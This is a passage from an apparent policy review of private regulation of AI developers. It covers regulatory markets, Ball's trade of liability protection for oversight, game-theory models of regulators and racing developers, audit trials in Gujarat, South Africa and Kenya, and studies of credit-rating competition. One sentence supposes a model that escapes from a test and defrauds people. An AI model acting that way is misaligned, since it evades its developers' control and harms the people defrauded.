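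They expect private regulators to seek licences in many countries, which would give the market several accreditors. In their example, seven regulators check whether face-recognition systems treat different groups equally. Regulators 1 to 3 audit the training data, regulators 4 to 6 run statistical tests on the results, and regulator 7 uses jury-like panels of people. One country licenses all seven, a second refuses regulator 7, and a third refuses regulators 1 to 3. A developer that hires regulator 4 can sell in all three countries, while one that hires regulator 1 can sell in only two.

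A regulator therefore gains clients by satisfying more governments, which rewards methods that even the most sceptical government trusts. But Hadfield and Clark also expect developers to lobby a country to accept the regulator they already use, and think poorer countries could rely on the licensing decisions of richer ones. If several countries copy one government's decision, any mistake in it spreads to all of them.

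### Liability protection in return for oversight

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) drew on the idea of regulatory markets but made participation voluntary. He was then a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813. The bill began as a similar scheme with broader protection from lawsuits.

Ball starts with liability. Victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball expects AI to become a general-purpose technology like the telephone, with so many uses that no developer could answer for all of them. He adds that judges and juries have no special knowledge of AI and that a single bad ruling could set the American industry back by months. He accepts that the most advanced developers need oversight, but doubts that one public regulator could adapt fast enough. He argues that several private bodies could try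 different methods, and that competition would stop their rules from becoming steadily more complex and expensive.

He therefore proposes that a government commission license private bodies, which developers may choose to join. A developer that joins must meet the body's published standards and pass an annual audit. In return, it gains protection from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. It stays liable for its own use of them, for instance if a model escapes from a test and defrauds people. It also loses the protection if it acts recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence.

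To counter a race to the bottom, Ball would let the commission revoke the licence of a private body that it finds negligent. Every developer that the body certified would then lose its protection, including those that did nothing wrong. This gives careful developers a reason to avoid lax bodies, because they could lose their own protection after another client's disaster.

The strength of this reason depends on the chance of revocation. In the earlier example of SB 813, a certificate saved a developer $10 million in expected damages, and a lenient body required $2.5 million less safety work than a strict one. The developer should choose the strict body only if it thinks the lenient one is at least 25 percentage points more likely to lose its licence. If developers keep their protection for harms that occurred before the revocation, they lose less than $10 million, so the difference in likelihood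 must be larger.

The threat of revocation may also weaken as more developers join the same lenient body. If most of the industry has joined, revoking the body's licence would expose all those developers to lawsuits at once, so a commission might well hesitate. Ball calls revocation a blunt measure and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct, which makes such hesitation more likely.

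One of his optional changes would limit the full shield to incidents below a certain size, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that, the developer would have either no protection or only a rebuttable presumption of care, like the one in the amended SB 813. Developers would then have a reason to care about a certifier's quality even if the commission never revoked a licence.

Hadfield and Clark would require every developer to buy regulation from a private regulator, whereas Ball would make joining voluntary and attract developers by giving accredited ones more protection from lawsuits. The developers that most fear lawsuits, probably the rich and well-known ones, have the most to gain by joining. Victims have little reason to sue a small company with few assets, so such companies may stay out, in which case the accredited developers would not be representative of the industry.

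### A game between developers and regulators

In *Both eyes open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) built a mathematical model to find out how a government should pay private regulators. They used evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy others who earn more instead of working out the best strategy in advance.

The model has 50 regulators and 50 developers. Each regulator first decides whether to invest in good tools and staff. A high-quality regulator makes this investment, which costs 1, and catches an unsafe developer with probability 0.6. A low-quality regulator doesn't invest and catches nobody. Developers observe this choice and then follow one of three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when the regulator is high-quality.

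In one model, developers race in pairs for a prize worth 100 times the number of rounds the race would take at safe speed. Safety measures cost 1 per round. In the main example, a developer that skips them moves 1.5 times as fast but has a 60 percent chance of a disaster that destroys its prize. A regulator that catches an unsafe developer slows it to half the safe speed, which leaves it with a one-in-three chance of beating a safe rival.

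An unsafe developer that faces a safe rival and a low-quality regulator always wins, and because it finishes sooner, the prize is worth 150 a round. It keeps the prize 40 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is 60. Under a high-quality regulator, it escapes detection with probability 0.4, which contributes 0.4 × 60 = 24. The regulator catches it with probability 0.6, but it still has a one-in-three chance of receiving 100, which adds 20 for a total of 44. The same reasoning gives the other payoffs, ignoring a small income that developers earn along the way.

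| Developer's conduct | Rival's conduct | Payoff, low-quality regulator | Payoff, high-quality regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 49 | 49 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 60 | 44 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −1 | 39 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 30 | 19 |

Under a low-quality regulator, each developer earns more by being unsafe, whatever its rival does, even though both would earn more if both were safe. Under a high-quality regulator, each earns more by being safe, whatever its rival does. A high-quality regulator can therefore make developers safe without catching anyone, which is why the method of payment matters.

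Bova and colleagues compare two ways for a government to pay regulators, each with a payment of 1.2 per developer. Under a bounty, the government pays a regulator only when it catches unsafe conduct. Under what they call vigilant incentives, the government always pays, but takes the money back if it finds that the regulator missed unsafe conduct. If both rival developers are unsafe, the regulator has to catch both to keep its pay, which a high-quality regulator does with probability 0.6² = 0.36. A regulator's earnings are the payments it keeps minus the cost of quality.

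| Developers' strategy | Bounty, high quality | Bounty, low quality | Vigilant, high quality | Vigilant, low quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

Bounties fail in the bottom row. Once a regulator invests, its clients become safe, so it catches nobody and has no income to cover its costs. A larger bounty does not help, because there are no violations to collect it on. Vigilant pay rewards the deterrence itself, because the good regulator keeps its money when its clients behave and the bad one loses it when they do not.

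Bova and colleagues study which behaviour lasts by considering the six possible combinations in which all regulators act alike and all developers act alike. Occasionally, one player tries a new strategy, which either dies out or spreads through that player's whole group before anyone experiments again. A strategy with the same payoff as the old one takes over with a probability of 1 in 50, and one with a higher payoff takes over more often. These probabilities determine how much time the market spends in each combination.

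With bounties, the market nearly always has low-quality regulators and unsafe developers, so developers behave as if there were no regulators. With vigilant pay, the most common combination is a high-quality regulator with developers that are safe because of it. But once developers are always safe, a low-quality regulator earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2, so regulators grow complacent and unsafe conduct can return.

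The payment must also exceed 1, the cost of quality, or regulators will not invest even when investing would make their clients safe. If it exceeds about 2.8 (1 divided by 0.36), regulators invest even when investing does not make their clients safe. Bova and colleagues count this as a drawback because such regulators slow down developers in cases where risk-taking is beneficial in the model.

Bova and colleagues also assume that the government always discovers what a regulator missed. If it discovers only some misses, a low-quality regulator often keeps its pay. At a payment of 1.2, high quality is then more profitable for the regulator only if the government finds at least 83 percent of the misses. At a payment of 2.4, the government must still find at least 42 percent. Bova and colleagues say that vigilant pay requires a government with strong monitoring of its own, but a government that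 could reliably find most unsafe conduct would need private regulators less.

### What counts as too much regulation

Bova and colleagues tried speed advantages (*s*) from 1 to 5 and disaster risks from 0 to 100 percent. Without regulation, two safe developers together earn more than two unsafe ones when the risk is above 1 − 1/*s*, but developers settle on safe conduct only when the risk is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). At a speed advantage of 1.5, these thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Risks between the two thresholds form a "dilemma zone", in which developers choose to be unsafe although they would be better off if all were safe.

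Below the dilemma zone, enforced safety counts as overregulation in the model. A 30 percent chance of disaster is therefore treated as worth taking at a speed advantage of 1.5, and a 70 percent chance at a speed advantage of 4. This is because "society" in the basic model consists only of the developers, and an unsafe developer loses only its own prize in a disaster. As an illustration, Bova and colleagues suppose that language models carry a risk of around 50 percent and a speed advantage of around 4, and conclude that private regulators would mainly bring overregulation, though few people who might be harmed would agree.

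The same assumption affects their comparison with direct regulation. A government regulator with equally good detection deters all unsafe conduct in the dilemma zone, but private regulators do not. Bova and colleagues still prefer the market, because private regulators stop investing where they cannot change behaviour, while the government carries on and slows developers down. When they include harm to outsiders in the model, regulation becomes more valuable and overregulation eventually becomes a minor concern. Much of the market's advantage over a government regulator should then disappear too.

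### When developers choose their regulator

In the model, each developer is matched with a regulator and cannot look for a more lenient one. Regulators compete only in the sense that they copy colleagues who earn more. The model therefore shows how pay affects diligence, but not whether letting developers choose their regulator would undo the benefit.

Bova and colleagues expect that developers in a real market would pay more for favourable treatment. In the model, a developer with a safe rival earns 49 if it is safe and 60 if it is unsafe and undetected, so it could pay up to 11 for leniency. An honest high-quality regulator earns 0.2. If both sets of payoffs are in the same units, the government would have to raise its payment from 1.2 to more than 12 to outbid the developer, far above the level at which overregulation begins in the model.

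Bova and colleagues argue that a market with many regulators is harder to capture because even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them. But a developer that can choose its regulator needs to collude with only one. Their argument is stronger if the government assigns regulators to developers, as effectively happens in the model.

### Voluntary commitments in a race

Private regulation may also be optional, as in Ball's scheme. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models developers that can promise to be safe and face a penalty only if they break the promise. A commitment takes effect only if both rivals make it. The race is nearly the same as in the model of private regulators, and the two models share an author.

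| Strategy | Offers to commit | When both have committed | When there is no agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed punisher | Yes | Safe; punishes a rival that cheats | Unsafe |
| Committed non-punisher | Yes | Safe; leaves punishment to others | Unsafe |
| Cheat | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Independent and safe | No | Does not apply | Safe |
| Independent and unsafe | No | Does not apply | Unsafe |

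Committed developers take safety measures only when their rivals also commit. An uncommitted rival therefore cannot exploit them, but it can exploit an independent developer that is always safe. A developer that promises to be safe and then breaks that promise can exploit any developer that trusts it.

Whether a developer gains by cheating depends on how much punishing it slows the punisher. A safe developer moves at speed 1 and a cheat at 1.5. If punishment slows the cheat by 1 and the punisher by 0.3, the punisher moves at 0.7 and the cheat at 0.5, so the punisher wins. If punishment slows both by 1, the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5 and wins. Han and colleagues find that some cheats survive when punishment slows the punisher this much. An outside institution can solve the problem by imposing the penalty itself, since it is not in the race and loses nothing by punishing.

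When punishers lose little by punishing, the dominant strategy depends on the level of risk. Independent unsafe developers dominate at low risk, committed punishers in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and independent safe developers at high risk. Penalising all unsafe conduct, whether or not the developer has made a commitment, also makes developers act safely at low risk, which is again a loss in the model. Han and colleagues present the freedom not to commit as the main advantage of commitments, but it is an advantage only if the developer that takes the risk also bears it.

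### The size of the accreditation gap

Like a committed developer, an accredited one has promised to be safe and faces a penalty if it is not. But accreditation usually covers a developer's conduct towards everyone, so an accredited company would not normally be free to abandon its safety measures whenever it faced an unaccredited competitor. Han and colleagues report similar overall safety when committed developers stay safe without an agreement, but an uncommitted rival can then exploit them.

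The payoffs from the main example show how much extra benefit accreditation would have to bring to prevent this. Suppose that accredited developers are always safe, unaccredited ones are always unsafe and nobody detects unsafe conduct outside the scheme. Against an accredited rival, a developer earns 49 with accreditation and 60 without it, so the extra benefit must be at least 11. Against an unaccredited rival, it earns −1 with accreditation and 30 without it, so the extra benefit must be at least 31, nearly a third of the prize.

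The required benefit therefore falls as more developers join, from 31 when nobody else has accreditation to 21 when half of the possible rivals do and 11 when all of them do. A benefit of 20 would keep a scheme going once most developers belonged to it, but would not persuade the first ones to join. Governments that want a voluntary scheme to spread may need to offer more at first, for instance by buying only from accredited developers for the first few years.

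A gap based on lawsuits could also lower unaccredited developers' expected earnings if courts made them pay for the harm they caused. Accreditation would then need to offer less to attract them.

### Where the numbers come from

The results of these models follow from assumptions and are not evidence of how firms have behaved. Bova et al. and Han et al. chose values for the prize, the speed advantage and the penalties instead of estimating them from developers' records. They also modelled populations of 50 or 100 players that learn by copying one another, whereas a few large companies build the most advanced AI. Bova et al. acknowledge that such companies may plan further ahead and copy less.

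The case against bounties relies on another strong assumption, that developers can see how good their regulator is before deciding how to behave. If they could not, some would misjudge it, and a good regulator would still catch unsafe developers. A bounty above about 1.7 would then cover the regulator's costs as long as its clients remained unsafe. Developers probably know more about their auditors than the public does, but perhaps not enough to adjust their behaviour as precisely as they do in the model.

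The detection rate may be the easiest parameter to base on real data. Bova and colleagues suggest that governments estimate it from the reliability of existing audits of advanced AI in related sectors, which would require back-checks of those audits.

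## Randomised trials of audits and accreditation

Researchers have back-checked commercial auditors on a large scale in the Indian state of Gujarat, where private firms measure pollution from factories. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change who chose and paid the auditor at about half of the factories studied. Their experiment is probably the best test so far of taking the choice of auditor away from the client, and of pooled payment, which Anthropic has suggested for AI evaluators.

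### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit an audit every year. Under the old system, the plant hired and paid an audit firm, which visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The rules required the regulator to certify audit teams and recertify them every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Firms that filed inaccurate reports could lose their certification.

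Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees. This gap suggested that some audits were not done properly. An audit firm that skipped the measurements could undercut one that took them. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees.

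The experiment ran for two years, 2009 and 2010, and covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new scheme and left 240 under the old system. The new scheme made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
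- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings without warning, typically about ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect it. For fine particles in smoke, these auditors had reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit, but 59 percent of the back-checks were above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, compared with 19 percent of the back-checks. Auditors seem to have made up figures low enough to pass but not so low as to look odd. Across all pollutants,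 about 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new scheme cut that figure by about 80 percent, to roughly 5 percent of readings. It did not end the practice, since auditors in the scheme still reported more particle readings just under the limit than the back-checks found.

The new scheme changed how individual firms reported, rather than simply attracting more honest ones. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself over the two years and found that it was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. This is a problem for any accreditor that hopes to protect standards by screening auditors for integrity, because the regulator had certified all these firms, and the same firm could be fairly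 honest with one client and dishonest with another.

### The effect on pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new scheme (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary), and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. But the share of readings within the legal limit was 60 percent under the new scheme and 57 percent under the old system, a difference that could be due to chance.

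Pollution could fall without bringing more plants within the limit because some plants were so far above it. For one common measure of organic waste in water, the limit was 30 milligrams per litre and the average back-check reading was 191. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per litre, would still leave the average plant far above the limit.

The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, which fits how the regulator punished plants. It ordered or threatened closure or disconnection in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant was less than 1.5 times over the limit, but in more than 70 percent where a plant was over ten times the limit. Honest reports were therefore a serious threat only to the worst polluters. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely high readings under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect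 fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had reason to think the high readings were real.

Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that, per plant, the scheme cost $1,300 and produced benefits worth $7,300. They warn that these estimates depend on strong assumptions and leave out part of what plants spent on reducing pollution.

### Which part of the package worked

Plants in the new scheme received the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that each part depends on the others, which is sensible but was not tested. If a pool pays the auditor but the plant still chooses it, the plant can look for a lenient one. If someone else assigns the auditor but nobody checks its work, the plant can pay it secretly. With back-checks alone, auditors still have a reason to be lenient, because leniency wins clients.

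There is some weaker evidence on two of the parts. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported in the new scheme rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. But the number of audit firms in the scheme also rose that year, from 18 to 27, so accuracy pay may not explain the whole increase. Accuracy pay avoids the problem that Bova and colleagues found with bounties, because an auditor earns the same for a correct report whether the plant is clean or dirty.

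The evidence on back-checks comes from the old system, in which plants chose and paid their auditors. Auditors in that system reported more accurately if they had recently had a surprise back-check. Duflo and colleagues call this result tentative. If it is right, a government could improve audits somewhat by funding back-checks, while still letting companies choose their auditors.

Mayhew and Pike (2004), in *Does investor selection of auditors enhance auditor independence?*, ran a laboratory experiment that varied who could hire and fire auditors. Auditors compromised their independence less often when investors had this power than when managers did. Investors lose money when accounts are false, so they have a reason to choose a strict auditor. The equivalent for AI might be to let insurers or large customers choose the auditor, but they would not necessarily care about harm to outsiders.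 A laboratory experiment also leaves out much of what ties a real auditor to its client, such as years of working together.

### Hospital accreditation in KwaZulu-Natal

*The Impact of Accreditation on the Quality of Hospital Care* (Salmon, Heavens and colleagues, 2003) reports an experiment on how accreditation affects hospitals that seek it. The experiment covered 20 randomly selected public hospitals in the South African province of KwaZulu-Natal. Ten entered an accreditation programme in 1998, and the other ten, the control group, had to wait about two years.

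The accreditor was COHSASA, a private non-profit organisation. It assessed each hospital against about 6,000 criteria in areas such as management, infection control and pharmacy, reported the weaknesses and helped staff to correct them. A new team then assessed the hospital again. A separate group of researchers measured eight indicators of quality that were not part of COHSASA's scoring. All figures in the table are on a scale of 0 to 100, and the last column shows how much more the programme hospitals improved than the control hospitals.

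| Measure | Programme hospitals, before and after | Control hospitals, before and after | Difference in improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| COHSASA's overall score | 48 → 78 | 43 → 43 | +30 |
| COHSASA's critical criteria | 38 → 76 | 37 → 38 | +37 |
| Nurses' views of care | 59 → 61 | 61 → 57 | +6 |
| Patient satisfaction | 87 → 92 | 87 → 90 | +2 |
| Teaching patients about their medicines | 43 → 43 | 42 → 40 | +2 |
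| Finding medical records | 85 → 78 | 79 → 68 | +3 |
| Completeness of medical records | 47 → 49 | 49 → 45 | +6 |
| Completeness of notes on operations | 70 → 73 | 65 → 70 | −2 |
| Labelling of medicines on wards | 66 → 82 | 46 → 50 | +12 |
| Sanitation | 60 → 63 | 50 → 56 | −2 |

The programme hospitals doubled their score on the accreditor's critical criteria, while the control hospitals barely changed. Of the eight independent indicators, only nurses' views showed a statistically significant improvement. Even that is weak evidence, because if the programme had no effect on any of the eight, and they were statistically independent of each other, there would still be about a one in three chance of at least one significant result.

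COHSASA's scores and the researchers' measures differed most where they assessed similar things. COHSASA's score for housekeeping in the programme hospitals rose from 37 to 73, but the researchers found that sanitation, including soap, running water and clean toilets, improved slightly less than in the control hospitals. The share of wards with working toilets fell from 85 to 77 percent. COHSASA's score for pharmacy services rose from 41 to 75, but patients reported no better explanations of their medicines.

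One explanation is that hospitals did what the accreditor measured. Salmon and colleagues suggest that staff may have started with the easier criteria, such as writing job descriptions and posting procedures, which did not require doctors to change how they worked. This would be means-ends decoupling, because the hospitals did meet the criteria.

The researchers may also have missed real improvements. They first measured their indicators about ten months after COHSASA's initial assessment of the programme hospitals, and again an average of only eight months later. Some hospitals may have improved before the first measurement or after the second. With ten hospitals in each group, the study could also easily have missed a modest effect, and the 12-point gain in the labelling of medicines may be real. COHSASA's chief executive, who chaired the study's steering committee, was among those who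 blamed the measurements. He had an interest in this explanation, but the problems with timing were real. The indicators also did not include deaths or infections, because the researchers could not find reliable enough data.

COHSASA's own scores may also have been too generous, because it supplied or hired the assessors, who presumably knew which hospitals were in its programme. But only one programme hospital had gained full accreditation by the end of the study, so COHSASA was not granting accreditation easily.

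An AI developer's safety should be measured separately from its compliance with the accreditor's criteria. A developer preparing for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit will probably produce better risk assessments and records, but finding out whether its systems are safer would require counting incidents or testing the systems in ways that do not affect the certificate. Compliance might improve less among AI developers than it did among hospitals, because COHSASA coached the hospitals it assessed, and ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers from advising their clients in this way.

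### Inspections and closures in Kenya

In *Randomized Regulation*, Bedoya, Das and Dolinger (2023) studied all 1,348 health facilities in three Kenyan counties, including unlicensed ones. They grouped the facilities into 273 local markets and randomly chose the markets in which government inspectors would enforce new minimum standards for patient safety. Inspectors scored each facility on a checklist. Unlicensed facilities and those with very low scores faced immediate closure, others received deadlines to improve, and the best had less frequent inspections.

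Assigning whole markets at random reduces the distortion caused when organisations outside a scheme react to it. The researchers could compare markets with and without inspections, and so include the effects on every facility, including any that opened or closed.

Three to eight months after the inspections ended, the researchers scored the facilities themselves. Facilities in inspected markets scored 0.49 standard deviations higher on average than those elsewhere. Private facilities improved more than public ones. Even the best facilities improved, although they had the least to fear from inspectors. Prices for the average patient did not rise, and people used health facilities as much as before.

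The government was less successful at removing unlicensed facilities. Private facilities that were unlicensed at the start were 8.9 percentage points more likely to close in inspected markets. But new facilities replaced them or the old ones reopened, often without a licence, and unlicensed facilities as a group ended up with about as many patients as before. The researchers calculate that 87 percent of the improvement came from changes within facilities that stayed open, and only 5 percent from the exit of poor ones.

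In some of the inspected markets, facilities also had to display a grade from A to D. Adding these grades to inspections backed by sanctions made no difference to the results. Bedoya and colleagues suggest that patients could already see much of what the checklist covered, such as whether staff used a new needle. Customers of AI developers can see far less of what an audit would check, so grades might matter more to them.

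As in KwaZulu-Natal, the main measure of success was the checklist that facilities had prepared for. The result deserves to be taken more seriously here because the researchers did the final scoring instead of the inspectors, and because the largest gains were in buildings, equipment and supplies, which cost money. But Bedoya and colleagues had no independent data on patients' health, so they had to assume that better scores would lead to fewer infections and deaths.

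### From factories and clinics to AI developers

The Gujarat reforms relied on cheap and fairly objective back-checks. A team from a college could return to the same chimney and measure the same pollutant with the same technology. Some claims about AI can be checked in a similar way. If a developer keeps the version of a model that an auditor tested, a second team can rerun the tests and compare the scores. But auditors may also have to judge whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, and two competent teams can disagree about that. Paying auditors for accuracy would then reward them for predicting the second team's opinion, whether or not that opinion is correct.

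Back-checks are also a stronger deterrent when each auditor produces many readings or reports. If each reading has a 20 percent chance of a back-check, an auditor that falsifies ten readings has an 89 percent chance of having at least one of them repeated by a college. At the same rate, an AI auditor that falsifies three reports in a year would have only a 49 percent chance of being back-checked on any of them. One remedy is to back-check every audit of an advanced developer. That may be affordable because there are few of these developers, but it would need a second team with the same skills and the same access to confidential systems.

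Random assignment is harder to copy for AI audits. In Gujarat, more auditors wanted to join the new scheme than it could use, and one could easily replace another. Few organisations can audit the most advanced AI systems, and each needs time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year when learning about a client is expensive. This would save money, but it would also give the auditor more time to grow close to the developer. If only two or three auditors qualify, each can expect to audit the same developers again, and may hope to work for one of them later. California's new laws allow a developer to dismiss a strict auditor, and random assignment would still prevent that.

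The organisations in these trials also had much less power than a leading AI company. The Gujarat study covered small and medium-sized plants, with less than about $2 million of capital investment. In the year before the study, the regulator had cut off the electricity or water of about one plant in ten. Accurate reports changed the behaviour of the worst polluters because this threat was believable. A government might hesitate to shut down one of its largest technology companies, and an honest audit would then have less effect. But an advanced AI developer needs scarce staff and a great deal of computing power, so it could not close and quietly reopen as easily as a Kenyan clinic could.

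Researchers could run closer tests on ordinary uses of AI, such as hiring or credit-scoring software. Enough companies may sell these products to assign auditors at random to half of them and then re-check the audits in both groups. This would show whether AI auditors slant their reports in their clients' favour, as Gujarat's auditors did, though it would not settle what works for the few companies that build the most advanced models.

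None of these trials varied the number of accreditors. Gujarat had one regulator that certified auditors, COHSASA was the only accreditor in the South African trial, and the Kenyan government ran all the inspections in its scheme. In Gujarat, dozens of audit firms competed for clients under the old system and often filed false reports. Many of the same firms reported much more honestly when they no longer had to please the plants they audited. Having many auditors therefore need not lower standards if clients cannot choose among them, but the experiment did not test whether fewer auditors would have been more honest under the old system.

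## Statistical studies of competition among certifiers

Several statistical studies compare markets with more and fewer competing certifiers, a number the randomised trials did not vary. Because this number was not assigned at random, the researchers had to rule out other explanations for their results. The most detailed studies cover credit ratings and vehicle emissions tests in the United States. Rating agencies and testing garages are certifiers, one level below accreditors, so their behaviour is only indirect evidence of what competing accreditors would do.

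### Fitch's growth in the bond market

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Ratings run from AAA down to D, and those of BBB− or better count as investment grade. Regulations stop some insurers and other investors from holding bonds rated below investment grade, so a good rating has legal value in addition to the information it gives about risk. The company that issues the bond usually pays for the rating.

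Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the credit rating market. Fitch grew through a merger in 1997 and two acquisitions in 2000, and its share of bond ratings in the median industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the fact that Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others. Between 1995–2000 and 2001–2006, its average share rose from 17 to 42 percent in real estate but only from 12 to 15 percent in transport. If competition makes agencies lenient, Moody's and S&P should have relaxed their ratings more for property companies than for airlines and hauliers.

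Becker and Milbourn tested this on ratings from 1995 to 2006, allowing for permanent differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year. When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher (one standard deviation), about one company in five had a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A−. Also allowing for permanent differences between companies and 18 measures from company accounts reduced the figure to one in nine, which was only weakly significant. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have the most to gain from a better rating.

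Becker and Milbourn found that ratings were worse guides to risk where Fitch had a larger share. Investors demand more interest on bonds they consider risky, and the link between ratings and interest rates was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high (31 percent) than where it was low (13 percent). Higher ratings alone would not show that quality had fallen, because a dominant agency may be too harsh and competition could correct it, but such a correction should have made ratings better guides to risk.

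Ratings also became worse at predicting default. Companies rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade companies to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks because it doesn't control for year or industry. The underlying coefficients imply that defaults rose from about 0.3 to 0.5 percent among investment-grade companies but fell from about 2.4 to 1.0 percent among the rest. If the agencies had only moved the best of the weaker companies up to investment grade, the companies left behind should have defaulted more often, so better years for borrowers probably explain part of the change. With controls for year, industry and company accounts, ratings still lost almost two-thirds of their power to predict default. But when Becker and Milbourn also let the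 predictive power of ratings vary by year and industry, the effect was smaller and only weakly significant. The sample has fewer than 200 defaults, so finer tests are unlikely to settle the question.

Certifier shopping is unlikely to explain these results. S&P and Moody's rated nearly every corporate bond sold publicly in the United States, even when the issuer refused to pay, so a company could not suppress a bad rating. Fitch also did not simply attract the best bonds, because the bonds it rated tended to have slightly lower ratings from the other two agencies. Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition reduced the future profits that S&P and Moody's expected to earn from a good reputation, which is the mechanism in the theory of deliberate leniency. Becker and Milbourn did not observe those profits directly.

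### The dispute over cause

Because Fitch chose where to grow, its market share and ratings could rise together without either affecting the other. This would happen if, for example, property companies became safer in ways that their accounts did not show, and Fitch happened to hire property specialists at the same time.

Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had grown mainly in industries that were hard to judge, and it doesn't seem to have. They found no consistent relation between Fitch's market share and an industry's borrowing or profits, and company accounts predicted default equally well where Fitch's share was large and where it was small.

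They also replaced Fitch's actual share with a forecast based on its 1995 share, which later events could not influence. The forecast assumed that Fitch's share would grow fastest in the industries where it had started smallest. The estimated effect on ratings became larger, but it varied so much between versions of the test that they advise against relying on its size. The estimate could also be biased because Fitch started with large shares in finance and utilities. If those industries became riskier than others for unrelated reasons, the change would be wrongly attributed to competition.

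Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, rejected the causal interpretation. They found no relation between Fitch's market share and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. This seriously challenges Becker and Milbourn's case, which depends on comparing industries. It does not prove that competition had no effect, because strict controls also remove some of the variation that could reveal one.

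*Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017), a later review, treats the question as open for corporate bonds. Its lead author also worked on the re-examination, so the review is not independent of that study. It finds a clearer pattern in structured products (securities built from bundles of loans such as mortgages), where researchers have strongly associated competition with inflated ratings.

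Access to information may explain the difference. An agency can rate an ordinary company from its public accounts without the company's cooperation. The issuer of a structured product can avoid an unwelcome rating by withholding the information an agency needs. AI developers are more like issuers of structured products, because an auditor can't see their internal tests or unreleased models without permission. Evidence from the better-studied corporate bond market may therefore understate the risk that AI developers will shop among auditors.

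### Official recognition of a new agency

The US Securities and Exchange Commission recognises certain rating agencies, whose ratings regulators and investors use to decide who may hold a bond. The effects of recognising a new agency are relevant to California's designation of AI auditors, which will also give official standing to private judgements.

In 2003 the US Securities and Exchange Commission recognised DBRS, a Canadian rating agency. According to the review by Bae and colleagues, Kisgen and Strahan studied companies that DBRS had already rated. Companies with a higher rating from DBRS than from Moody's and S&P could borrow more cheaply after the recognition, particularly around the investment-grade line. Borrowing costs did not change for companies whose DBRS rating was the same or lower. If recognition had only made investors trust DBRS more, its low ratings should have affected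 borrowing costs too. Recognition seems to have made only favourable ratings more valuable, which gives companies a reason to seek out a lenient agency.

The value of one more lenient opinion also depends on the rule for combining opinions. Until July 2005, a leading bond index run by the bank Lehman Brothers used the lower of the Moody's and S&P ratings. It then switched to the middle of the Moody's, S&P and Fitch ratings. A bond rated BB+ by one of the first two agencies and BBB− by the other had been below investment grade, but under the new rule a BBB− from Fitch made it investment grade. A law that accepted any one AI certificate would reward leniency even more than the new index rule did. If the law instead used the lowest result, a developer would gain nothing by adding a lenient certifier.

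Research on other countries gives mixed results. *Market power and credit ratings globally and Japan* (2023), an article from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, describes a study of S&P's ratings before and after the United States recognised JCR, a Japanese rival. S&P's ratings of Japanese companies rose relative to its ratings elsewhere, which the researchers attribute to S&P's weaker position in Japan. However, JCR's share of the market fell from about 70 percent when it gained recognition to 60 percent later, so any added pressure on S&P did not come from JCR gaining share.

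*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after DBRS did. DBRS appeared relatively lenient, and the older agencies may have become stricter to distinguish themselves from it. The number of rivals alone is therefore not enough to predict how an established certifier will behave. The study also links stronger regulatory pressure to less rating inflation.

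### Emissions tests in New York

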